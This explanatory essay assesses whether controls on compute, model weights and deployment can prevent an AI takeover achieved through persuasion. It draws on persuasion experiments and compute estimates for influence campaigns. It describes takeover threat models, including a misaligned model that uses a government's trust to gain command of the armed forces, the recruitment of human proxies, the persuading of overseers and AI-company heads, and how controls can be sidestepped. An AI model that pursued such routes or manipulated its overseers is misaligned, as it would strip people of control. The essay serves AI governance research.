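# Do controls on compute, model weights and deployment protect against AI takeover by persuasion?

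## The claim that compute, weight and deployment controls cover every route to takeover

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive power that people can no longer take back. Many proposals for preventing one would limit the chips that developers use to build and run AI models, guard finished models against theft, or restrict who may use them. These controls act before any harm reaches its target. Part of their appeal is that if governments and companies can control the hardware and the models, they may not have to guess how a takeover would happen. Nobody can list every way in which an AI system might take power, let alone block each one, but all of them require a capable model, and the most capable models have needed a great deal of specialised hardware.

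People who claim that these controls cover every route to takeover mostly have hacking and biological weapons in mind. The claim is less obviously true of an AI system that gains power by influencing people. If it does not hold for such a system, a country could adopt every available control and still be vulnerable to takeover by persuasion, possibly without noticing, because persuading a minister does not look like an attack.

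### Three routes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which treats takeover as a sudden loss of control to a rapidly improving system, notes that arguments for this scenario typically do not explain how the catastrophe would physically happen. The route to takeover matters a great deal when judging a control, because a control works by withholding something the route needs.

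A cyber-led route relies mainly on breaking into computer systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that uses the methods of North Korea, which has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. The agent copies itself into scattered datacentres, diverts money to larger projects, and reads private communications so that it can blackmail or manipulate its opponents. A weapons-led route relies mainly on physical or biological force. In another of the paper's examples, an AI hijacks humanoid robots, uses them to disperse bioweapons, and rebuilds infrastructure under its own control once nobody can resist. That sequence also starts with a hack, so the labels only indicate which means the AI mainly relies on.

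A persuasion-led route to takeover relies mainly on influencing people. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a short scenario on a website about dangerous AI capabilities, has an AI combine communication, social engineering and long-horizon planning. For example, a government might come to rely on a model that gives it good advice for years. The model could then use that trust to argue, one decision at a time, for handing procurement, policing and finally command of the armed forces to automated systems. This model would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower erosion of control that requires no misaligned model, in which firms and armies delegate to AI because those that refuse fall behind.

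"Persuasion" here covers both honest argument and manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the research, defends this broad usage because people and AI systems told to change someone's mind tend to mix the two, often with no clear line between them. This makes enforcement harder, because a filter can look for instructions for making a nerve agent, but a persuasive message may contain only true sentences.

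### Chips, weights and access

A current AI model is a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Developers find these numbers through training, in which a program repeatedly feeds the model text and other data and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Most models then go through post-training, a shorter stage that shapes how they behave, such as which requests they refuse. Once the model is in use, each reply is a new calculation with the finished weights, called inference. Training and inference both use compute, which means both the processing and the chips that supply it. Processing is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication.

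Training a model takes orders of magnitude more compute than using it once. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that 10^26 FLOP, more than any publicly known model had used at the time, would cost at least $100 million from a cloud provider. They estimate that running one copy of a finished model might take a few dozen chips. Inference uses the larger share of compute across the industry because so many people use the popular models at once, but someone running a single copy needs only enough compute for that copy.

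A compute control limits who may obtain chips, or how much computation a developer may use in one training run. Some laws set a training-compute threshold above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. A weight control keeps the numbers a model learns in training from spreading, because anyone who has these weights can run and alter the model. Developers of open-weight models deliberately give up this control by letting anyone download the weights. A deployment control limits who may use a model hosted on a company's own servers, and for what. The company can screen customers, watch for abuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model.

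Hendrycks and colleagues argue for controls on compute, weights and deployment, which they call compute security, information security and AI security. The last also includes training models to refuse dangerous requests. They compare these controls to those on fissile material and chemical precursors, and justify them by the risk of bioterrorism and attacks on power grids and water systems. The government tests they propose would check whether a model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Their suggested international red line would prohibit releasing the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. A model that was exceptionally good at winning trust but knew no virology would pass the tests and fall outside the red line. They also present the controls as a way to buy time for society to become more resilient, but their examples of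 resilience are hardened infrastructure and stockpiles of protective equipment, which would do little to stop an AI that relied on persuasion.

### Why chips look like the place to act

The case for controlling compute is the best developed of the three. A training cluster is hard to hide because it fills an industrial building and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of households. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which isn't possible with a file they have already copied. Regulators can count chips and measure each one's operations per second. Very few firms can make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML could build. They call these properties detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. In their comparison, no other input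 to AI, whether data, algorithms or human talent, scores high on all four.

Rules on deployment would not be enough by themselves, because a single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that inspectors could hardly find every copy, and a thief can pass the weights on. Some harms also spread beyond the place where the model runs. A pathogen design needs no further computing once it is written down, and much the same is true of a belief once somebody holds it.

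But copies of a model can run on little hardware, which makes deployment rules leaky and also puts those copies beyond the reach of chip controls. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and expect that small-scale uses of compute that could pose major risks will need other approaches. For example, they cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with $200 and one graphics chip. They also recommend exempting consumer-scale hardware from the rules entirely, to protect privacy and ordinary commerce.

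Later work suggests that the gap has widened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways to gain capability without a large new training run. One is fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original run's compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of inference has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. It concludes that compute-based rules offer few ways to control small downloadable models on consumer machines.

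The compute needed for any fixed level of ability shrinks each year, but Sastry and colleagues argue that the frontier advances too. As long as more compute produces more ability, the strongest models should stay with a few large developers whom a regulator can find. The value of compute controls against takeover by persuasion therefore depends largely on whether such a takeover needs the strongest model of its day or only a model above some fixed level. If the persuader has to outdo rival AI systems that advise the same people, it probably needs to be near the frontier. If it only has to outdo unaided humans, the hardware that can run a good enough model gets cheaper every year, and compute controls become less effective.

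### The argument that persuasion slips past

The case against relying on these controls can be put as follows.

1. A model that is already deployed can do the persuading that a takeover would require.
2. Running a model for that purpose takes little inference compute.
3. Persuasion needs no physical materials of the kind that governments restrict, such as pathogens or enriched uranium.
4. A limit on an input stops a route only if the route needs more of that input than the limit leaves available.
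5. Therefore limits on compute and materials do not stop a persuasion-led takeover.

Premise 4 is close to a definition. The others are claims of fact, and evidence bears on them unequally.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which treats changing someone's mind and gaining power as a single ability. Researchers can test the first by having people talk with models of different sizes and measuring how far their opinions move. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reported on experiments in which AI systems reliably out-persuaded expert humans in text. Such experiments can't show whether a model could win control of a state and keep it, which would take planning over years, managing many people who may distrust one another, and a good deal of concealment. Those skills might depend on training compute even if persuasiveness in a single conversation does not. If so, a cap on training compute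 could prevent any model from turning persuasion into a takeover, even if many chatbots were still persuasive.

Premise 2 can be checked mostly by arithmetic: count the people a campaign has to reach and the words each would read, then estimate the cost of the computing. But a developer can also use inference compute to make a model better, for example by having it draft many answers and keep the best one. A persuader that worked this way would need more chips than the premise allows. It might still escape notice, because the thresholds in present rules apply to training compute and not to inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found this gap in a survey of European, American and British instruments.

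Premise 3 is true of conversation, but it may not stay true until the end of a takeover, because an AI system that governs through human followers still depends on them to run the power stations.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion applies only to controls on compute and materials, not to controls on weights and deployment. A company that hosts a persuasive model can, in principle, read the conversations and switch the model off. The word "already" in premise 1 also limits the conclusion, because although a cap on training cannot remove an existing model, it could have prevented that model and could still prevent a better one.

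### Would slightly superhuman persuasion be enough?

The more serious versions of the argument for AI takeover by persuasion assume much less skill than it would take to make anyone obey a single sentence. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the skill with which Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained control of states would be enough. An AI system could pick a human proxy, or more realistically several, and help them do the same. It would need to rule through them only until it had built the infrastructure to do without humans. The essay claims that a twentieth-century dictator's power would make this possible, since such a dictator could order a country to produce whatever the military required. Modern surveillance would also make the proxy's subordinates easier to control.

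The other friend objected that power resembles an efficient market, where somebody has already exploited anything easy to exploit and other people have responded. Software doesn't change while an attacker probes it, but societies notice strange events, adapt and push back. *Persuasion Tools*, an older Center on Long-Term Risk piece that its author labels speculation, includes a similar idea. It opens with the fear that future systems will produce the most convincing possible argument for any conclusion and any audience, but it also suggests that people might stop taking arguments at face value and start asking who is making them.

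*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that political talent has repeatedly beaten the market in times of crisis, and that AI itself is likely to bring crises, for example through mass unemployment. Luck mattered to the dictators, but an AI system could wait for its chance, back many proxies at once and drop those who made no progress. The essay cites "AI psychosis", in which chatbot users form delusions and damage their own lives, as evidence that people are open to recruitment, though it grants that these users are probably more mentally ill than average. It also describes the heads of AI companies as a smaller and more valuable set of targets. They were drawn to the work because they expected AI to turn out well, and they are inclined to think well of what they have made. An AI system that won one of them over could reach the company's users and slip spyware into the code that the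 company's models write for others.

I̶t̶ is easy to grant too much to the historical argument.

The essay's examples are all people who gained power, though it concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. They also had parties and soldiers, and Bonaparte had an army before he had a state, so their careers show that power can be gained through other people, but not that persuasion alone is enough. None of them took over the whole world, and their regimes did not last, whereas a takeover in the sense used here is permanent. Backing many proxies also has a drawback as well as an advantage, because each failed attempt is a warning to everyone else.

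The objection is weaker for an AI that people already trust. If people respond to dangerous arguments by trusting only familiar sources, they will be safer from strangers but not much safer from an assistant they have consulted every day for three years.

Readers of the essay raised further doubts. One noted that humans have been under evolutionary pressure to persuade one another for a very long time, so machines may surpass them at mathematics well before persuasion. Another suspected that power would spread out if everyone had a persuasive AI. The sharpest question was what an AI system would do with its influence if it could not yet run a civilisation without people. One reader answered that it would convince everyone that the problem of controlling AI had been solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and then take over. On that account, the persuasion-led route does eventually need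 hardware, so premise 3 fails at the last stage, but by then the AI would have persuaded the people who control the hardware.

### Who is persuading, and what a control can do about it

Much of the disagreement about these controls arises because people picture different persuaders. An authorised model is one that its developer chose to run, like the government adviser in the earlier example. An outside copy is a model running beyond its developer's control because somebody stole, leaked or downloaded the weights, or the model copied itself out. A human operator is a person who uses a model to influence others.

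Campaigns run by human operators belong in the comparison, even though they are not AI takeovers, since any power they win goes to the operator. These are the campaigns that companies and governments have had to deal with in practice, so they provide evidence about which controls work. Also, a person whom an AI system has recruited as its proxy may look, from the outside, exactly like a person using AI as a tool.

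A control could protect against any of these persuaders by keeping the capability from existing, denying it to that persuader, or stopping its use. The table gives the most one could hope for in each case.

| | Authorised model | Outside copy | Human operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the capability from existing | A cap on training compute, if persuasive skill needs that much | The same cap | The same cap, unless a smaller model will do |
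| Deny it to this persuader | Little: the developer has chosen to run the model | Security around the weights, before they escape | Customer screening for hosted models; no public release of weights |
| Stop it in use | Monitoring, restriction or withdrawal by the developer | Finding the machines and shutting them down | Account bans for hosted models; little for downloaded ones |

A cap on training compute must be in place before the model is trained, and must be set below the level at which dangerous persuasion appears. Securing the weights does not help if the developer has published them. Stopping a model in use requires someone who notices the problem and has access to the machine. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the point of inference, and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. Their readiness assumes that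 a cooperative company runs the model and that the user has low to medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. A copy outside the developer's control has no cooperative host unless it runs on servers rented from one.

Every control in the table also depends on people, such as the official who refuses a licence, the security team that investigates an odd transfer of data, or the executive who orders a shutdown. An AI system that relied on hacking or weapons would have to get past these people, but one that relied on persuasion could try to persuade them to help it. It could start before they had any reason to think of it as a threat.

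## Does more training compute make a model more persuasive? The UK experiments

A cap on training compute can weaken an AI persuader only if persuasive skill depends on training compute. The main evidence on whether it does comes from Britain. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 19 AI models tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues. The researchers came from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, which brought the participant count to 76,977.

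### How the experiments measured persuasion

The team recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a model. The team instructed the model to argue for a particular position and randomly assigned it one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts. Participants had to stay for two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes, although they earned nothing extra for continuing. Afterwards they rated the same statements again.

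A control group gave its ratings without a persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. An effect of 10 means that people who talked to a model ended up, on average, 10 points closer to its position than people who did not, rather than that one person in ten changed sides.

A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message from the same model. When the team contacted the GPT-4o participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, which is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

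### A shallow slope

Commercial models differ in much more than size, which makes it hard to compare them by compute. The team therefore gave the same post-training for ordinary conversation to open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The smallest had used about 7 × 10^21 FLOP in pre-training, and the largest roughly 5,000 times as much. The team also tested commercial models as their developers had released them, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, and relied on outside estimates of their compute.

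They then fitted a straight line:

effect = a + b × log10(pre-training compute)

Across all models, persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). It rose by 1.83 points among the open-weight models with identical post-training, and by 0.32 points among the commercial models. The interval for the commercial models ran from −1.18 to 1.85, so those data don't show whether the larger ones are more persuasive than the smaller ones.

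Scaling up compute brings diminishing returns in persuasion, since each further 1.59 points takes ten times as much compute. The team estimated the effect of the frontier models of early 2025 at 10.6 points. On the fitted line, a model with ten times their compute would reach about 12.2 points, and one with a hundred times about 13.8.

Individual models scatter widely around this line:

| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Effect (points) |
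| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 × 10^23 | about 6 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | about 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | about 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.05 |

The two versions of GPT-4o had the same estimated pre-training compute but different post-training. The newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive in a head-to-head test. Based on the fitted line, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute (10 to the power of 3.50/1.59) to get that gain from scale alone, and about 80 times as much even with the steeper slope for open-weight models.

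However, "equal scale" here means equal pre-training. These figures leave out the compute, possibly considerable, that OpenAI spent on post-training the newer version. A regulator who counted all the compute behind each version might find a difference that the study could not detect. The comparison also doesn't show which change in post-training made the newer version more persuasive, or whether OpenAI intended that result.

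### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The team also tried two methods designed to make models more persuasive. In the simpler one, they trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's output.

1. The team collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people, along with each person's ratings before and after.
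2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on these conversations, so that it could read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the person's opinion would move.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn.
4. The scorer rated all of them, and the person saw only the reply with the highest predicted effect.

The persuading model's own weights stay the same throughout. The gain comes from extra computation during the conversation.

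Choosing replies in this way added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 across Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion weights, few enough to run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which Hackenburg and colleagues describe in the preprint as matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial frontier models gained only 0.63 points on average. The team suggests this is because those models' replies are more alike, which leaves the scorer less to choose between.

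GPT-4o was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about fifty times as much as Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama figure, about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, comes from a common rule of thumb: multiply the number of weights (8 billion) by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text (15.6 trillion), and then by six. On the fitted line, a model trained with one-fiftieth of the compute would be about 2.7 points less persuasive, so choosing among replies made up for roughly all of the difference. A training-compute threshold between the two figures would cover GPT-4o but not the Llama model.

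The scorer was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so every reply that reached a participant had gone through a large model. The experiment therefore does not show that a small model on a laptop can match a large one. By a rough count, GPT-4o used more compute processing a dozen replies at each turn than it would have used writing the replies itself. Repeating the method exactly would require tens of thousands of rated conversations and access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company could refuse. In this setup, a deployment control might have worked where a threshold on training compute would not.

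The result shows that the small model could already sometimes write replies as persuasive as GPT-4o's, but it had no way to identify them. Judging replies may well be easier than writing them, in which case a small scorer might be enough to pick out the persuasive ones.

Later work tests parts of this idea. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes small models that learned by trial and error to persuade a listener simulated by Llama-3.1-8B. They also became better at persuading listeners simulated by other models, so they had learned more than the quirks of one model. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid using a compute-intensive judge by probing a simulated listener's predictions at each turn and rewarding the persuader according to how the listener's beliefs appear to change. Both methods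 reduce the need for a large scorer, but both involve one AI model persuading another, and the same arguments may not persuade people.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on persuasive arguments from a dataset that Anthropic released, without using a scorer to choose the model's replies. They then had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Opinions moved by 0.178 on the study's scale after texts from the trained model, 0.103 after texts from an earlier version of the same model, and 0.055 after texts from GPT-4. A further round of training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments had no measurable additional effect.

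The comparison with GPT-4 is doubtful evidence that a small model can beat a large one unaided. GPT-4 had no effect in this experiment beyond that of a neutral text, which moved opinions by 0.056, although other researchers have found it quite persuasive. The participants also read fixed texts instead of talking to a model, and the team did not register its plan in advance. It is safer to conclude that a fairly light round of training made a small model more persuasive. The British team gained nothing from imitation, and the results may differ because it tested conversations instead of single texts. None of these studies pairs a small persuader with a small scorer in live conversation with people, which would settle the question.

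### Why the models persuade, and why they beat experts

Post-training and prompting had large effects in the British experiments, and this seems to be mostly because they changed how many factual claims a model made. Models told to present facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

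The models' claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, though, because when the team told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate. So one effect of more training compute is greater accuracy, which does little to change minds in a nine-minute conversation.

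The same mechanism helps explain why AI can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with several kinds of human persuader. The strongest were 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and beat random members of the public by 8.2 points.

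The team then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 took part. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. The coached debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the team limited it to roughly their message length and speed. Without restrictions, the AI wrote about 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. With the limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

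A cap on training compute wouldn't remove this advantage, because small models also write long messages quickly. A company that hosts a model could limit the length and speed of its messages, but someone running a downloaded copy could ignore those limits. A small model still might not beat the debaters, because every AI system in the study was a frontier model, and matching coached debaters at equal length and speed takes some skill. Llama-3.1-8B reached 9 points with its large scorer, close to the debaters' 8.3 points before coaching, but the two studies used different issues and control groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

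The team also tested whether people would donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of their bonus, and those who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 points more, over three times the canvassers' effect.

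Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and when the team offered people a new bonus, it found no detectable effect on donations either. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the original effects remained after a month, compared with about 14% here. The studies differ in several ways, but the most likely interpretation is that most of the change wears off within a year unless somebody renews it.

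### Signing a petition

The slope of 1.59 points describes opinions, but taking power through other people requires them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. People who had talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in a second, than people who had talked to a model about a neutral topic.

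The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight prompts in the second experiment. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But the prompts also ranked differently on the two outcomes. The instruction to present facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine every technique.

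Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI system looking for human followers would presumably start with sympathetic people, so the signature results may be more relevant, even though signing a petition takes little commitment. Nobody has measured how this kind of influence changes with training compute. The petition study can't be used to estimate this because it compared frontier models and prompts, not models of widely different sizes with the same post-training.

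### Differences between frontier models

Leading models from the same year differ in how persuasive they are, which suggests that scale is not the main source of persuasive skill. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models on 19,145 participants, using the American issues of a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. It measured the share of people who took the model's side, so its numbers are not comparable with the British ones. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted that share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on the pooled figures are wide, but Claude came first and Grok last on both issues.

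The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-5 shifted the share by 20.4 points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11.0 with the facts-and-evidence instruction from the British experiments, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst models. The facts-and-evidence instruction helped Claude and Grok, however. These results count against a general rule that AI persuasiveness depends on the number of factual claims, but they support the British finding that it depends heavily on how people train and instruct the model.

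Chen and colleagues are more favourable to scale, concluding that general gains in capability are making models more persuasive. In an earlier experiment, a 2024 model had done no better than campaign advertisements. The 2025 models clearly beat them. On immigration, they shifted the share by 20.3 points on average, against 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. That conclusion may be right, but newer models differ from older ones in both compute and post-training, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

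### What a cap on training compute would change

If the slope from the UK experiments is accurate, a cap on training compute would be a weak control on persuasion in single conversations. Limiting developers to a tenth of the compute they would otherwise use would reduce the persuasive effect by about 1.6 points out of 10.6. Halving the effect would require cutting compute by a factor of about 2,000. Starting from the estimate for GPT-4.5, that would leave roughly 10^23 FLOP, less than Meta used to train a model that runs on a laptop.

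A cap on training compute would do little to limit how persuasive AI becomes. Frontier models already outdo the unaided human experts in these experiments at persuading people in text, so a cap would come too late if a persuader only has to beat humans. If it has to beat rival AI systems, a tenfold lead in compute adds less than half the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o. This conclusion is weaker for a developer's own frontier model than for a human operator with an open-weight model, because post-training at the frontier may take a lot of compute, and a cap that counted it would slow some of the gains that the tenfold estimate leaves out.

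The case for a cap therefore has to rest on the long-range planning that a takeover would require, which these experiments did not measure. The teams paid strangers to have one conversation of about ten minutes with a model. Because the effects fade quickly, a persuader trying to gain power would have to talk to people repeatedly, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

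Models' ability to run a long campaign may be rising quickly, even though their effect in one conversation rises slowly. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months for six years, a more than thousandfold increase. This evidence is indirect, because the tasks were not persuasion and the increase came from better methods as well as more compute.

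A more useful experiment would give models of very different sizes the same post-training and several weeks of contact with the same volunteers. Each model would have to get the volunteers to do something together that none could do alone. If success rose steeply with model size, a cap on training compute would meaningfully help protect against takeover by persuasion, even if every laptop could run a model that wins arguments.

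## How much computing a mass influence campaign needs

A cap on training compute cannot remove a model that already exists, so a compute control on that model has to limit the chips that run it. Whether this would hinder a mass influence campaign depends on how many chips the campaign needs.

### Rebuilding past campaigns

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), who works at the American research institute RAND, estimated the compute behind four kinds of harm that had already happened. The cases were an email fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015, a network of Twitter bots that posted about the Brexit referendum, an app that made fake nude images of real people, and telephone scams that use cloned voices.

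1. Break each campaign into the things a model would have to generate, such as posts, emails, images or seconds of speech.
2. Run open-weight models on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2017, and measure the operations and memory traffic that each task takes.
3. Add up the tasks and divide by the length of the campaign, to get the speed the hardware would need.
4. Repeat the sum many times with values drawn at random from a plausible range.

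The text models were Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. For the other tasks, Stable Diffusion generated images, a model from Meta generated speech, and OpenAI's Whisper transcribed speech. Puri scaled the text results up to models with 30 billion weights. The upper estimates also include a factor of ten for work that the task list might leave out, such as researching a victim or reasoning before each reply.

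Ten V100s would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for every campaign, and a buyer could get them on eBay for a few thousand dollars. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, would be enough for much of the estimated range. American export controls covered neither chip when Puri wrote.

These figures for producing the material assume that a model with 30 billion weights or fewer can do it well enough. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved this, but expects it to become true soon if it isn't already. Puri bases this expectation on benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models on the website Hugging Face. Over about a year, the model size needed to average 35% across six tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge fell roughly tenfold.

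Developers may have tuned some of these models to the tests, as Puri acknowledges, and none of the tests measures persuasion. But in the UK experiments, small models were only a few points less persuasive than large ones in a single conversation, so models probably don't have to get much smaller before a botnet could use them for persuasion.

### The Brexit botnet

The botnet is simple enough to work out by hand. About 13,000 accounts posted roughly 65,000 tweets in two weeks, and the largest version that Puri simulated has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. Writing one token takes about 2 FLOP for each weight in the model, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 30 billion weights:

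10^7 tokens × 3 × 10^10 weights × 2 FLOP = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

A modern data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If it does 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it can write the whole campaign in 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. The model also has to read something before writing each post, such as the tweet it is answering. Reading 150 tokens per post raises the total to a little under an hour and a half.

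The operator can spread the writing over 15 days, though. At that pace it takes about 5 × 10^11 operations a second, around 3% of what a V100 can do in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A limit on chips restricts how fast somebody can compute, so it would have little effect on a botnet that can work this slowly.

Running a campaign takes more than writing posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses "swarm" only for groups of AI agents that coordinate, respond to changing conditions and sustain a strategy together. It describes fully autonomous swarms as still mainly experimental, although small models on ordinary hardware can already write political messages in the voices of invented people. Coordination would take more computing, because agents have to read replies, keep records and plan. But even if they processed a hundred tokens for every one they posted, the computing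 for the Brexit campaign would take about two days on one modern chip.

### A hundred million conversations

A botnet needs little computing because tweets are short and the bots don't have to hold conversations. If an AI system instead had one 10,000-token conversation with each of 100 million people in a month, the conversations would total 10^12 tokens.

With an 8-billion-weight model, that takes 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a chip does about 7.8 × 10^20 FLOP in a 30-day month, so the campaign needs about 20 chips. Many larger models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active weights determine the FLOP needed. A model with 200 billion active weights needs 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 500 chips. That is 1/250 of the 10^26 FLOP training run that Sastry and colleagues priced at $100 million or more.

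The assumed length is a high estimate. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues ran in November 2025, the typical conversation had 757 words from the chatbot and 68 from the person, or about 1,100 tokens. Even if the chatbot reread the conversation so far at each of seven turns, it would process fewer than 5,000 tokens in total.

The assumed speed is easier to get wrong. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains why chips often run well below their peak speed. To write a token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes as long for one conversation as for many. If it serves only a few people at once, it spends most of its time fetching while its arithmetic units sit idle. By Erdil's formula, an H100 running a model with 16-bit weights needs about 300 simultaneous requests to keep those units busy. This slowdown mostly affects small operations,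 which need little compute anyway. A campaign on the scale assumed here would have about 21,000 conversations under way at any moment, even if each lasted only nine minutes.

Published measurements suggest that the assumed speed is reasonable for a large, well-run service. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each group of eight H100s processed 52,300 input tokens a second or generated 22,300 output tokens a second while running a large Chinese open-weight model. The model uses about 37 billion weights for each token, so each chip did around 5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second when processing input and 2 × 10^14 when generating output.

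The other large uncertainty is how much text the model generates that nobody sees, such as rejected drafts. In the UK experiments, a scorer picked one reply from at least 12. The table shows how such choices change the number of chips needed, if each runs for a month.

| Assumption | 8 billion weights | 200 billion active weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 tokens per conversation, about 30% of peak speed | 20 | 500 |
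| 1,100 tokens per conversation | 2 | 60 |
| 15% of peak speed | 40 | 1,000 |
| 12 drafts for every reply sent | 250 | 6,000 |
| 12 drafts, an equally large scorer and 15% of peak speed | 1,000 | 25,000 |

The last row roughly doubles the computing needed for drafting because the scorer has to read every draft, then doubles it again to allow for the lower speed. Demand would also peak when people are awake, so an operator who wanted to answer everyone promptly would need some spare chips.

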